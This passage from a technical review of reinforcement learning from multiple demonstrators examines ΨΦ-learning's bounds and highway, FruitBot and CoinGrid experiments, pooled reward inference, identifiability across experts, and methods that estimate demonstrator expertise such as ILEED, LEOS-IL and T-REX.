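The proof follows the earlier one with a few extra steps. Comparing the learner's reward with a demonstrator's through their preference vectors can be off by up to δ_r for each agent, which gives 2δ_r. An error in Ψ is multiplied by w when computing the value, which gives ‖w‖ δ_Ψ. A reward error of δ_r on every step adds up to δ_r / (1 − γ).

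The table gives the bound for φ_max = 1, a task distance of 0.1 and perfect successor features. The last column shows the largest possible loss when every reward lies between 0 and 1.

| Discount | Reward error | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 20,240 | 1,000 |

With a discount of 0.9, a reward error of one hundredth more than doubles the bound. The error accumulates within each estimated value, and again because the learner acts on those values at every step. CoinGrid used a discount of 0.9, so the bound could be informative there. FruitBot used 0.999, where the same error makes the bound about twenty times the largest possible loss.

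The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the Highway experiments, which used a discount of 1.0. The theorem requires a discount below 1, and its formula divides by zero at 1. Returns on the highway can still be finite because episodes end. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and demonstrators that act optimally for their own rewards, whereas ITD learning assumes that demonstrators choose soft-optimally, so they sometimes make mistakes.

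The learner's data isn't enough to calculate the bound, because one part of δ_r concerns the demonstrators' rewards, which the learner never sees, and δ_Ψ covers every action in every state, including those that nobody took. The theorem is more useful for explaining what the learner's performance depends on. The *ΨΦ-Learning* conference slides by Filos, Lyle and colleagues label the distance term "relevance of demonstrations" and the remaining terms "approximation error". A learner that has good estimates and shares similar preferences with some demonstrator should do well as soon as it knows its own w.

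### Driving among cars with the same, different or no useful goals

The main test of whether demonstrations speed up learning uses the highway simulation. At every step, the learner adds its own latest experience to B and sees what the five nearest cars did, so it collects other agents' behaviour about five times as fast as its own. Filos and colleagues compared three conditions, with three runs of each method.

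In the first condition, the other cars have the same objective as the learner, so copying them is a good strategy. Cloning and SQIL learned fastest, while DQN, which ignores the other cars, learned slowly. ΨΦ-learning was competitive with the imitation methods and did better than DQN with a cloning loss, which uses the demonstrations only indirectly.

In the second condition, which the paper calls adversarial, the other cars stand still, while the learner has to accelerate and reach a particular lane without hitting them. Cloning and SQIL did very badly. The two DQN methods did best, and ΨΦ-learning did about as well.

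The third condition is closest to real traffic. The cars and the learner differ in target speed, preferred lane and following distance, so each demonstrator is partly useful. ΨΦ-learning clearly outperformed every other method in this condition and came close to the best methods in the other two, so a designer who doesn't know what the surrounding drivers want would have good reason to prefer it.

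Three runs are few for learning curves, which often vary a lot with the random starting point. More would have been feasible, since a Highway experiment took about three hours on one graphics card. However, the comparison with DQN looks fair in one respect, because Filos and colleagues chose the settings that worked best for DQN out of 32 configurations in each environment, then used the same settings for ΨΦ-learning.

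FruitBot tests whether the method works from images. The learner watches three agents playing in parallel. One collects fruit and other objects. Another collects the other objects and avoids fruit, which is the opposite of the learner's goal. The third acts at random. All three may still be informative. The first shows how to reach fruit, the second shows how to avoid it, and the third shows what happens after actions a competent player would rarely take.

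ΨΦ-learning outperformed cloning, SQIL, PPO and PPO with a cloning loss in training that ran to roughly 100 million steps. It is unclear how much of this lead came from the demonstrations, because ΨΦ-learning and PPO would differ even without them. PPO adjusts a policy directly from fresh experience, while ΨΦ-learning extends Q-learning and reuses stored experience. Running ΨΦ-learning without demonstrations would have isolated their effect, but Filos and colleagues don't report that comparison.

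### Using one's own experience to predict others

The learner's experience also improved its predictions of other agents. During training, Filos and colleagues repeatedly gave the learner a new task. In the roundabout test described in the previous section, which had six possible actions at each step, cloning and ITD learning alone each predicted a little over 80% of the demonstrators' actions in held-out records. The full ΨΦ-learning algorithm predicted about 95%.

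PsiPhi-Learning attributes the improvement to the shared features. Each new task gives the learner different preferences, so its rewards correct a different combination of features. Better features then constrain the demonstrators' successor features, and therefore their predicted actions. For example, a learner rewarded for keeping its distance from other cars has to learn a feature for distance, which also helps to explain why another driver brakes.

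ΨΦ-learning trains the networks' shared first layers on the learner's experience as well as the demonstrations, whereas cloning used only the demonstrations. Some of the 15-point difference could therefore come from training on more of the roundabout rather than from using rewards, and the experiment can't separate the two. A cloning network that also learned to predict movement from the learner's experience would be a more informative comparison.

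### Switching to a new goal

In CoinGrid, the learner starts with recordings of agents that collect either red or green coins. After training the learner, Filos and colleagues changed its rewards and measured its performance after 0, 1 and 100 episodes of practice on the new task. Both methods reached the maximum score of 1.0 on every task after 100 episodes, so the table leaves those results out.

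| New task | SQIL after 0 or 1 episodes | ΨΦ-learning after 0 episodes | ΨΦ-learning after 1 episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect red and green | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Collect red, avoid green | 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Collect green, avoid red | 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Avoid both | −1.0 | −0.4 ± 0.2 | 1.0 |

SQIL's scores are what an agent would get by collecting both colours whatever the task. With no practice on the new rewards, a learner can't know at the start of the test episode that green has become bad. But ΨΦ-learning refits w before every action, so it may have changed its behaviour after its first penalty, which could explain its small advantage.

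One episode is enough because the learner only has to find the weights on the four features. It doesn't have to learn a new policy from scratch, even for a goal that none of the demonstrators had. In the corridor, for example, a learner that dislikes both coins equally has w = (−1, −1) with the original features. From cell 2, stepping left collects the red coin and is worth −1. Stepping right and then following either demonstrator is worth −0.81, because the unwanted coin comes later. So the learner steps right to cell 3, where both actions are worth −0.729. Whichever it chooses, GPI makes it turn back at the next cell. It therefore never collects a coin, which is the best possible outcome, although both demonstrators always walk to one.

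SQIL is a weak baseline in this test because it has no separate preference vector to update. An agent that learned its successor features from its own rewards, as in Barreto and colleagues' experiments, could also adapt by refitting w. The new finding is that refitting w also works with features learned largely from unlabelled behaviour. But CoinGrid is a small world with three colours of coin, and every transfer task concerned the two colours that the demonstrators had collected.

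### Does it fall back on ordinary reinforcement learning?

Filos and colleagues claim that ΨΦ-learning "gracefully falls back to standard RL" when demonstrations are useless or misleading, and that it keeps the unbiased long-run performance of reinforcement learning. The fallback is perhaps the method's most attractive promise, since a learner usually can't check beforehand whether the agents around it are worth learning from. The slides attribute the fallback to a theorem.

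If values are exact, bad demonstrators do no harm, because the learner assigns low values to their policies. This follows from the GPI theorem of Barreto and colleagues. GPI chooses from a set of policies that includes the learner's own, so the combined policy is at least as good as the learner's own. Theorem 2 is not enough to show this, because its bound grows as the demonstrators' preferences move away from the learner's.

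When values are estimated, the theorem allows a loss that grows with the largest estimation error, and adding a demonstrator can increase that error. With a discount of 0.9, an error of 0.05 allows a loss of 1, which is the full reward available in the corridor. The theorem also compares the combined policy only with the learner's own policy at that moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced a better policy by then, since a learner that follows demonstrators visits different states and so learns from different data.

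ΨΦ-learning updates the demonstrators' successor features only on the demonstrations in D. The learner's own experience changes Φ and the shared layers, but it doesn't directly correct a demonstrator's Ψᵏ. Suppose both versions of Ψᵏ contain the earlier overestimate of 0.929, which sent the learner back and forth between cells 2 and 3. Q-learning improves the learner's own estimates, but the best of them approaches the correct value of 0.9, which is still below 0.929. The learner could therefore keep walking back and forth however good its own policy becomes.

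Ordinary Q-learning would not get stuck like this, because each disappointing trip lowers the estimate that caused it. ΨΦ-learning could make the same kind of correction that Barreto and colleagues used. ITD learning includes a model of how each demonstrator chooses actions, so the learner could use that model to fill in the demonstrator's next action and train Ψᵏ on its own steps too. The published algorithm doesn't do this, so its long-run performance depends on the demonstrators' estimates not being so high that the learner keeps choosing worse actions.

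The evidence for the fallback is therefore mainly experimental, and most of it comes from the highway with stationary cars. ΨΦ-learning matched DQN there while the imitation methods failed, which shows that the learner can ignore demonstrators whose behaviour is plainly worthless to it. This is an advantage over cloning, which cannot detect that standing still is a poor policy.

But stationary cars are bad examples that are easy to learn to ignore, because they all do the same thing and a learner rewarded for accelerating soon finds that standing still earns no reward. Calling them "adversarial" is an overstatement, since no agent in the simulation tries to mislead the learner. A demonstrator that looked useful most of the time would be more dangerous. For instance, it might drive fast in the right lane but brake too late once in every hundred approaches. The learner would see high values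 in most of the records and might underestimate the risk of a crash. The FruitBot experiment included a random agent alongside two trained ones, so we can't tell from the good overall result whether the random agent helped or hurt. The experiments support only the claim that, in three runs, ΨΦ-learning didn't suffer from one obvious kind of useless demonstration.

### Later comparisons and remaining limits

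No independent group appears to have published a replication of these experiments. The closest later evidence comes from *Basis for Intentions*, which shares two of its three authors with the ΨΦ-learning paper. It ran each method ten times, using modified versions of the highway and roundabout simulations and a grid of coloured fruit.

One comparison method used the same network as the main method but was first trained on other agents' demonstrations, with the cloning and ITD losses, instead of on tasks with rewards. It did worse than the main method in all three environments. In a highway test where the demonstrator preferred the left lane, it showed no clear preference, while the main method chose the left lane 80% of the time. Another version omitted this first stage and was trained only on the demonstrations. It matched or beat the comparison methods in the fruit grid and on the highway,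 but did poorly on the roundabout.

The roundabout is also where the learner's own experience improved ΨΦ-learning's predictions most visibly. Together, these results make it more plausible that rewards produce better features than behaviour alone, at least in more complex environments. They don't test the rest of ΨΦ-learning, because *Basis for Intentions* tries to serve the demonstrator's goal and doesn't use GPI to pursue a different one.

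Filos and colleagues name two limits of ΨΦ-learning, the first being that it doesn't handle strategic settings. *MA-UITD* (2026) extends ITD learning to records of several agents acting together. It contrasts each agent's recorded action with alternatives that this agent alone could have chosen, and learns reward features for the group plus a preference vector for each member. However, it only infers rewards from recorded behaviour and has no learner with rewards of its own, so the part of ΨΦ-learning that uses the learner's own rewards still lacks a strategic version.

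The second limit is that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of demonstrators, and the pessimistic ensemble adds to it. A car that kept separate models of 1,000 drivers would have to train 2,000 sets of successor features, and GPI would have to evaluate all of them before every action. Filos and colleagues suggest replacing the separate models with a universal successor feature approximator, a single network that can cover many policies because it takes a description of a policy as an extra input (see *Predictive representations*).

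*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another way to reduce the computation needed to infer rewards. It fits one classifier to all the demonstrators' actions, which gives a small set of shared basis functions and a list of weights for each demonstrator. It then infers a reward for each basis function, plus one offset shared by all demonstrators, and combines them using the weights. With 1,000 drivers and eight basis functions, this takes nine regressions instead of 1,000. But the output is a reward for each driver, not a prediction of where that driver's policy leads, so a learner couldn't use it directly for GPI.

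## What many demonstrators with different goals reveal together

Having many demonstrators makes ΨΦ-learning slower, but it also gives the learner information that no single demonstrator could. Each agent mostly visits places that serve its own goal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent's behaviour can't rule out shaping of its reward, or any change to the reward in places its policy never reaches. A commuter who never drives near the harbour shows nothing about what she would like or avoid there. Other drivers do go to the harbour, and if their preferences combine the same few ingredients as hers, the learner can use their records to infer her preferences there. It can also learn from differences between drivers. If some keep long gaps and others tailgate under the same conditions, the learner can tell that drivers have preferences about distance.

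This argument has four premises:

1. The agents' preferences combine a small number of shared ingredients.
2. The shared ingredients show up in behaviour, since the learner never sees rewards.
3. Each part of the environment gets visits from a sufficiently varied set of agents.
4. Some rule selects one reward for each agent from the many shaped versions that fit.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Tran, Wan and colleagues, presents a method based on these premises. Like ITD learning, the method assumes shared dynamics and correct identity tags.

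### Filling the gaps in one agent's record

Suppose two drivers come to two bridges, and at each one they can cross or take a detour. The table gives their log-odds of taking the detour:

| Driver | Old bridge | New bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 1 |
| Nervous | 1.5 | never seen |

If dislike of bridges alone explains both drivers' choices, one row must be a multiple of the other. The nervous driver's log-odds are three times the other driver's at the old bridge, so they should be 3 at the new one, which means the nervous driver should take the detour about 95% of the time.

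With k ingredients, the log-odds of agent i choosing action a over a fixed reference action a₀ are

log [πᵢ(a | s) / πᵢ(a₀ | s)] = cᵢ₁b₁(s, a) + … + cᵢₖbₖ(s, a)

All agents share the patterns b, and each has its own weights c. A table of log-odds with this form has rank at most k. The patterns describe choices of action, so they aren't the reward features Φ.

The method's first stage is the shared classifier described in the previous section, with a penalty on the size of the patterns and weights. This penalty favours explanations with few patterns.

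With two actions and k patterns, each state needs visits from at least k agents, and each agent must appear in at least k states. Those agents must also differ, because k agents with the same mixture of preferences are no more informative than one. Tran and colleagues measure this pooled coverage with a coefficient:

c₀ = min over Δ of [ Σ d(i, s) ‖Δ(i, s)‖² / Σ ‖Δ(i, s)‖² ]

Here d(i, s) is the share of the records that show agent i in state s, and Δ ranges over the errors in the log-odds that the low-rank fit could make. The coefficient c₀ is positive if every such error would change a prediction somewhere the learner has data. It can therefore be positive even if an agent never visits some states. In the paper's smallest example, with two agents and two states, one agent never appears in one of the states, and c₀ is still at least 1/76.

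The main term in their bound on the total error in the log-odds is proportional to

(1/c₀) √[ kν log(2(N + SA)/δ) / n ]

for N agents, S states, A actions and n recorded decisions. The number ν grows when the records concentrate on one agent or state, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Four times as much data halves this term, but no amount of data helps if c₀ is zero.

They also tested whether coverage of this kind matters more than the number of records. In selected states, they deleted records from the agents that contributed most to one mixture of patterns. In comparison states, they deleted the same number of records without targeting those agents. The targeted deletions increased the error mainly along the affected mixture, as the theory predicts.

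### From action preferences to rewards

In the second stage, Tran and colleagues remove the ambiguity that shaping causes by using the convention described earlier, which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Only one reward function satisfies this convention, and it is a linear function of the logarithms of the action probabilities plus a fixed offset, so converting each shared pattern once is enough for all the agents.

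Tran and colleagues make this saving by simplifying the conversion. The exact version starts from log π, which equals the log-odds minus a term that makes the probabilities sum to one. That term generally doesn't have low rank, so keeping it would require a separate conversion for every agent. They leave it out, which can add false rewards for being in particular states.

Suppose a maximum causal entropy agent in the corridor values the red coin at 10. With "right" as the reference action, its log-odds of going left are about 1.6 in cells 2 and 3 and 8.4 in cell 4. The shortcut uses these numbers, up to shaping, as rewards for stepping left. An agent trained on them would walk back and forth between cells 3 and 4, collecting 8.4 on every round trip, and never reach the coin. If "left" were the reference action instead, the trained agent would go straight to the coin.

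The shortcut did much less harm in the experiments. The exact method did better in five of 12 comparisons, the shortcut did better in five, and two showed no clear difference. But the theoretical guarantee covers only the exact method, so it doesn't apply to the main results, which all come from the shortcut.

The experiments used the convention that the rewards for the available actions average zero in every state. A red-seeker's rewards break this convention in cell 2, where going left gives 10 and going right gives nothing. Tran and colleagues adjusted the true rewards to fit the convention before scoring the method, so their results don't show how much worse the method would do if the convention were false.

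### Why simple rewards can produce complicated behaviour

If every agent's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, it is tempting to assume that their behaviour has the same low rank. Three maximum causal entropy agents in the corridor show why it may not. The table gives their log-odds of going left:

| What the agent wants | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, worth 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
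| Green, worth 10 | −8.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Red, worth 10, and green, worth 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The last agent's reward is the red-seeker's reward plus half the green-seeker's. Adding their log-odds in the same way gives −2.6, 0.8 and 7.6, which is far from the last agent's actual behaviour. No other linear combination of the first two rows reproduces it, so the behaviour has rank three even though the rewards have only two features.

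This happens because the agent plans ahead. From cells 2 and 3 it usually heads for the red coin, so a green coin of modest value barely affects its choices there, but it affects them a lot in cell 4, where the green coin is one step away. Low-rank behaviour is therefore an extra assumption, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested this assumption by varying k in three simulations with four reward features. In one simulation, accuracy levelled off at four patterns. In the other two it kept improving beyond four, which suggests that behaviour there had a higher rank than the rewards. Using too few patterns reduced accuracy gradually, and using too many did little harm. A learner can check an assumption about behaviour against recorded actions, but it can't check one about rewards because it doesn't observe them.

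### Results in three simulations

FourRooms is a grid of four connected rooms where agents collect coloured objects and see only their surroundings. In Highway, drivers differ in how they value speed, collisions, the gap ahead and lane changes. RecSim simulates users of a recommender system who choose among ten items or skip them all, and who lose interest in a topic after clicking on it five to eight times.

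The table gives results with 128 agents. Each score is the correlation between an agent's inferred and true rewards in states that the agent never visited but others did, averaged over ten runs. "Separate fitting" applies the method of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* to each agent alone, and "four clusters" shares rewards among four types of agent.

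| Method | Decisions per agent | Highway | FourRooms | RecSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 100 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Separate fitting | 100 | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Four clusters | 100 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Shared patterns | 500 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate fitting | 500 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters | 500 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Sharing helps most when each agent has little data. With 100 decisions per agent on the highway, fitting each agent separately gets the direction of the rewards slightly wrong on average. In smaller populations with 10,000 decisions per agent, separate fitting does nearly as well as sharing on the highway but still does worse elsewhere. Fitting one reward to everyone's pooled data covers more states but does poorly because it ignores the differences between agents.

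As the number of agents N rose from 8 to 128, the running time grew roughly as N^0.21, or about 1.8 times overall. At 128 agents, the method was about 13 times faster than separate fitting on Highway, 6 times faster in FourRooms and 4 times faster in RecSim. Tran and colleagues also tried keeping the patterns fixed and learning only the weights for newcomers. The newcomers scored about 0.15 higher when the patterns had been learned from 128 agents instead of 8.

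In their most demanding test, Tran and colleagues changed the RecSim environment so that each user's favourite topic appeared less often, then computed a new policy from the inferred rewards. Their shared-pattern method earned the highest return across these changes. IQ-Learn and separate fitting lost about 17 percentage points of return for every extra tenth of the time spent in states missing from a user's record, while the shared-pattern method showed no clear loss.

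These results support pooling when the agents share ingredients. But the researchers built every reward from the same four features and chose or sampled the agents' weights themselves, so the first premise was true by design. They haven't yet tested the method on real behaviour. The transfer result comes only from RecSim because plausible changes to the other two simulations didn't push agents far enough into unfamiliar states.

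### One goal in different circumstances

Demonstrators with different goals can reveal ingredients those goals share, but the method still needs a convention to choose between rewards that differ only by shaping. That convention is sometimes unnecessary when demonstrators share one goal but face different circumstances. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives conditions under which the behaviour of two such agents determines their common reward up to a constant.

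For a maximum causal entropy agent with its noise scale set to 1, every reward that fits is a shaped version of log π, as explained earlier:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. One agent therefore leaves one free number per state. A second agent with the same reward but different dynamics or a different discount gives another expression for r, with its own v. Setting the two equal gives a system of linear equations. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails: identification is impossible if shaping the reward differently in each environment can make the two shaped rewards identical.

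In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a test a computer can run. A problem with |S| states has 2|S| unknown values, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

The corridor fails the test for two agents that differ only in their discounts, say 0.9 and 0.5. One altered reward adds 1 for stepping from cell 2 or 4 into a coin's cell, adds 1.45 for stepping from either of them into cell 3, and subtracts 1.4 for every step out of cell 3. Starting from cell 3, these changes lower the patient agent's discounted return by 0.5 and the impatient agent's by 0.9, whatever route they take to a coin. Neither agent has a reason to change its behaviour, so an observer can't rule out the altered reward from their records. This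 happens because every step takes an agent from an odd cell to an even one or back, and letting agents wait in place would solve it.

Rolland and colleagues prove that some ambiguity about the reward remains, however many experts the learner observes, in environments with a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of anyone's actions and of the other variables. Drivers may love sunshine, but their driving doesn't show it because they can't affect the weather. Restricting the reward to a few known features makes it easier to identify. The learner may also not need the exact reward, since under a further condition any reward that fits two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment.

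These results assume that the learner knows each agent's discount factor and that the agents share one reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the discount factors are wrong, the rewards that fit both agents may not include the true one. Lazzati and Metelli combine several pieces of evidence about one reward by keeping only the rewards that fit all of them. If a learner did the same with an optimal red-seeker and an optimal green-seeker, it would keep only rewards that make both directions equally good.

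### Learning the ingredients from one's own tasks

A learner can also discover the shared ingredients by pursuing many goals itself. In *Basis for Intentions*, by Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, an agent practises on tasks with known rewards before it studies a demonstrator. Practising in a simulator is usually cheaper than collecting demonstrations from people. When the agent begins studying the demonstrator, it starts from the average of its preference vectors for the practice tasks. If the demonstrator's behaviour resembles what the agent has practised, the agent mostly needs to adjust this vector, with small changes to the successor features.

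In the fruit grid, each practice task rewarded one type of fruit. The demonstrator wanted a mixture that the agent had never practised, with 80% red fruit, 20% orange and no green. After 100 demonstrations, the agent predicted the demonstrator's rewards better than the comparison methods did after 1,000. In all three environments, its policy surpassed the comparison methods' best results with at most about a third of the demonstrations. But even after 10,000 demonstrations in the fruit grid, its return was still 15 below the demonstrator's 40.

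### A preference that nobody else has

Pooling fails when one demonstrator cares about something that the others ignore. Suppose the cautious driver in the bridge example is replaced by one who doesn't mind bridges and takes either route equally often:

| Driver | Old bridge | New bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 |
| Nervous | 3 | never seen |

Any number in the empty cell now gives a table of rank one, so the low-rank assumption no longer helps to fill it in. The penalty on large values sets it to 0, and the classifier predicts that a driver who almost always avoids the old bridge will cross the new one half the time. Adding records from another thousand indifferent drivers would not change this prediction.

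This follows from the coverage condition of Tran and colleagues, which requires that the visitors to each state together represent every shared pattern. If only the nervous driver has any weight on the bridge pattern, that driver has to visit every state, which pooling was supposed to avoid. Checking predictions against held-out records won't reveal the error, because there are no records of the nervous driver at the new bridge.

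The problem is worse if the method fixes its patterns before it observes the nervous driver. No combination of weights can then express the driver's fear, even at the old bridge. The agent in *Basis for Intentions* has a similar limitation, because it keeps its reward features fixed while it studies a demonstrator.

In principle, one other driver with a mild fear of bridges would fill the gap. But if that driver's log-odds were only 0.05 at the old bridge, the method would have to multiply them by 60 to match the nervous driver's. Any error in the estimate for the new bridge would be multiplied by 60 too, so the learner would need either a lot of data from the mildly fearful driver or a few observations of the nervous driver at the new bridge.

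## Demonstrators of unknown skill

The pooling methods described so far treat every difference between demonstrators as a difference in what they want. But the nervous driver may avoid the old bridge because she dislikes bridges, or because she keeps missing the turn. A learner that interprets a lack of skill as a preference will infer the wrong reward, and one that copies unskilled demonstrators will learn their mistakes.

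### How demonstrators fall short

Some errors are random and vary from one occasion to the next. Others are systematic, as when a driver takes the same wrong turn every morning. Skill can also vary between tasks, so the same driver may be very good on motorways but bad at parking.

ITD learning represents a demonstrator's skill only by the length of its preference vector wᵏ. With the successor features fixed, a longer vector makes the better action more likely in every state. The length can therefore represent how often a demonstrator makes random errors, although a long vector may also mean strong preferences. It can't represent systematic errors, because no length makes the worse action more likely than the better one, or skill that varies between states, because it affects all states at once.

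ITD learning can still fit such behaviour, but only by changing the inferred reward. Suppose a demonstrator wants only the red coin and chooses well in cells 2 and 3, but picks at random in cell 4. A soft-optimal agent picks at random only when both actions have the same value. Stepping left from cell 4 is worth 0.81 of a red coin, so the learner concludes that the green coin is worth 0.81 of a red one. Under Boltzmann rationality, this explanation exactly fits the behaviour in all three cells, so the learner cannot rule it out from the demonstrator's records alone.

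### Comparing demonstrators who share a task

Other demonstrators' records can help if everyone is attempting the same task. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, make this assumption. Their method, ILEED, learns one good policy π* together with each demonstrator's expertise ρ in each state. It models demonstrator i as

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

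where |A| is the number of available actions. A demonstrator with an expertise of 1 follows the good policy, and one with an expertise of 0 picks uniformly at random. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, low expertise instead widens the spread around the good action.

ILEED calculates demonstrator i's expertise in state s from two short lists of numbers. One list gives how much each of a few hidden skills matters in that state, and the other gives how good the demonstrator is at each skill. ILEED multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the policy and both sets of lists together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise were fixed at 1, the method would be ordinary behaviour cloning.

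Records from a single state aren't enough to determine the demonstrators' expertise. Suppose one demonstrator steps left 90% of the time and another 60%. If the good policy always steps left, their expertise is 0.8 and 0.2. But if the good policy steps left 90% of the time, their expertise is 1 and 0.25. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the good policy is unique if the learner knows which skills each state requires and the states overlap enough in those skills, because misjudging everyone's expertise in one state would then cause wrong predictions in others. In practice the learner also has to estimate which skills each state requires, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

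Left is better under both explanations because the method assumes uniform noise, which never makes a bad action more common than a good one. The method therefore cannot represent a systematic error.

ILEED outperformed cloning by a wide margin on data that matched its assumptions. In a grid game with moving obstacles, where nine of ten simulated demonstrators acted almost at random, ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1 and cloning scored 0.18. The gain was smaller with real people. Six operators of varying proficiency controlled a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Across seven subsets of their recordings, ILEED averaged 66.4% success and a cloning network with memory averaged 61.6%. When trained on all the recordings, both methods reached 78%.

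In another experiment, three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three consecutive tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The best of them scored 0.44, while ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70. But when the demonstrators acted well half the time outside their specialities, the best one scored 0.90 and ILEED scored 0.86. This experiment was the only one in which letting expertise vary between states helped.

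Estimates of expertise can be informative even when the learned policy is poor. Beliaev and colleagues divided online chess players into five groups by rating and trained ILEED on their endgames without giving it the ratings. Its estimates ranked the groups correctly, rising from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two were nearly equal.

### When bad behaviour has a pattern

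An inexperienced driver doesn't turn the wheel at random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, replace uniform noise with an unknown bad policy. In their model, each state-action pair comes from either a good policy or a bad one, and all demonstrators share both policies. Demonstrators differ only in their expertise α, the fraction of their pairs that comes from the good policy. Their method, LEOS-IL, begins with an offline stage:

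1. *Guess the expertise levels.* The starting values are random numbers between 0.1 and 0.9.

2. *Learn to recognise the demonstrators.* A classifier predicts which demonstrator produced each pair. It makes this prediction through a score f(s, a), the probability that the pair came from the good policy.

3. *Update the expertise levels.* Each demonstrator's new α is the fraction of its pairs with a score above 0.5.

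4. *Alternate between steps 2 and 3.* If the final levels are almost identical, the method starts again with new guesses.

5. *Ask an expert about five pairs.* If most of the answers contradict the scores, the method reverses every score and every expertise level.

Identity tags can help distinguish good pairs from bad ones because better demonstrators produce more of the good pairs. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, with expertise α = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The probability that a pair came from the better demonstrator is 0.1 + 0.8f, where f is the probability that the pair is good. If the classifier's estimate of this probability is 90%, the pair is good (f = 1), and if it is 10%, the pair is bad (f = 0). But if both demonstrators had the same expertise, the estimate would be 50% for every pair, and the tags could not be used to tell good pairs from bad.

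The expert's answers are necessary because the records fit equally well if the good and bad policies are swapped and each α is replaced with 1 − α. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped explanation. In the experiments, one answer worked about as well as five, because the answer only has to show which group is which. The method also assumes that some pairs certainly came from the good policy and others certainly from the bad one.

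The scores come from recorded behaviour, so they may be wrong in states that only the learner visits. LEOS-IL therefore has an online stage in which the learner practises, using −log(1 − f) as its reward, while the scoring network continues to train. The network is still trained to recognise the demonstrators, but also to give low scores to the learner's own behaviour and intermediate scores to blends of that behaviour and the best recordings. After each round, the method reselects the highest-scoring fraction k of the recordings.

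Training that gives the learner low scores makes sense while the learner is a novice. As the learner improves, its behaviour becomes hard to tell apart from the good recordings, and this training starts to corrupt the scores. LEOS-IL therefore freezes its selection of recordings once the selection has almost stopped changing.

Even perfect scores wouldn't guarantee a good policy, because the learner might earn more reward by staying among a few high-scoring pairs than by doing the whole task. Pan and colleagues prove that the learner recovers the good policy only under a condition that rules this out.

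LEOS-IL was tested on four simulated robots. Six demonstrators each supplied 5,000 pairs, drawn from a fully trained policy and an early version of it. When expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, LEOS-IL scored at least twice as high as each competing method. The table shows the results of the harder test, where only 5–15% of each demonstrator's pairs were good. GAIL, in the fourth column, had the advantage of receiving only the good pairs.

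| Robot | Bad policy | Best competing method | GAIL, good pairs only | LEOS-IL | Good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 1,473 | 5,542 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 3,976 | 9,194 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 49 | 244 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 1,140 | 3,533 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

The online stage matters most when expertise is low. After the offline stage, only 52% of the Ant pairs that the method classed as good were actually good, and the online stage raised this to 98%. Removing the repeated selection of recordings lowered the final score from 5,932 to 3,316, and removing the freeze lowered it to 1,018, below the bad policy's score. The estimated expertise levels were too high (0.15–0.25 for true values of 0.05–0.15), but they ranked the six demonstrators correctly.

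For these results, Pan and colleagues set k to the true average fraction of good pairs, which a learner with unlabelled records wouldn't know. On Ant, where the true fraction was 0.1, k = 0.05 did almost as well, but k = 0.2 reduced the score to 1,757. Guessing too low is therefore much safer than guessing too high. The researchers also built the data from the same mixture that the method assumes. Six real people would probably each make different kinds of mistakes, which these experiments don't test.

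### Extrapolating from worse to better

Suppose a driver completes three laps in 100, 90 and 80 seconds. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes these laps nearly optimal, which gives the learner little reason to drive any faster. But if somebody ranks the faster laps higher, a penalty for each second explains the ranking, and a 70-second lap would be better still under that reward.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. It takes trajectories ranked from worst to best and trains a network to predict a reward for each state. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total predicted rewards of two trajectories, the probability that j is the better one is

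exp(Rⱼ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Training raises this probability for every pair in which j ranks higher. In practice, T-REX compares short segments of trajectories instead of whole ones, so a few rankings provide many training examples. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the predicted reward. Neither step requires the demonstrators' actions.

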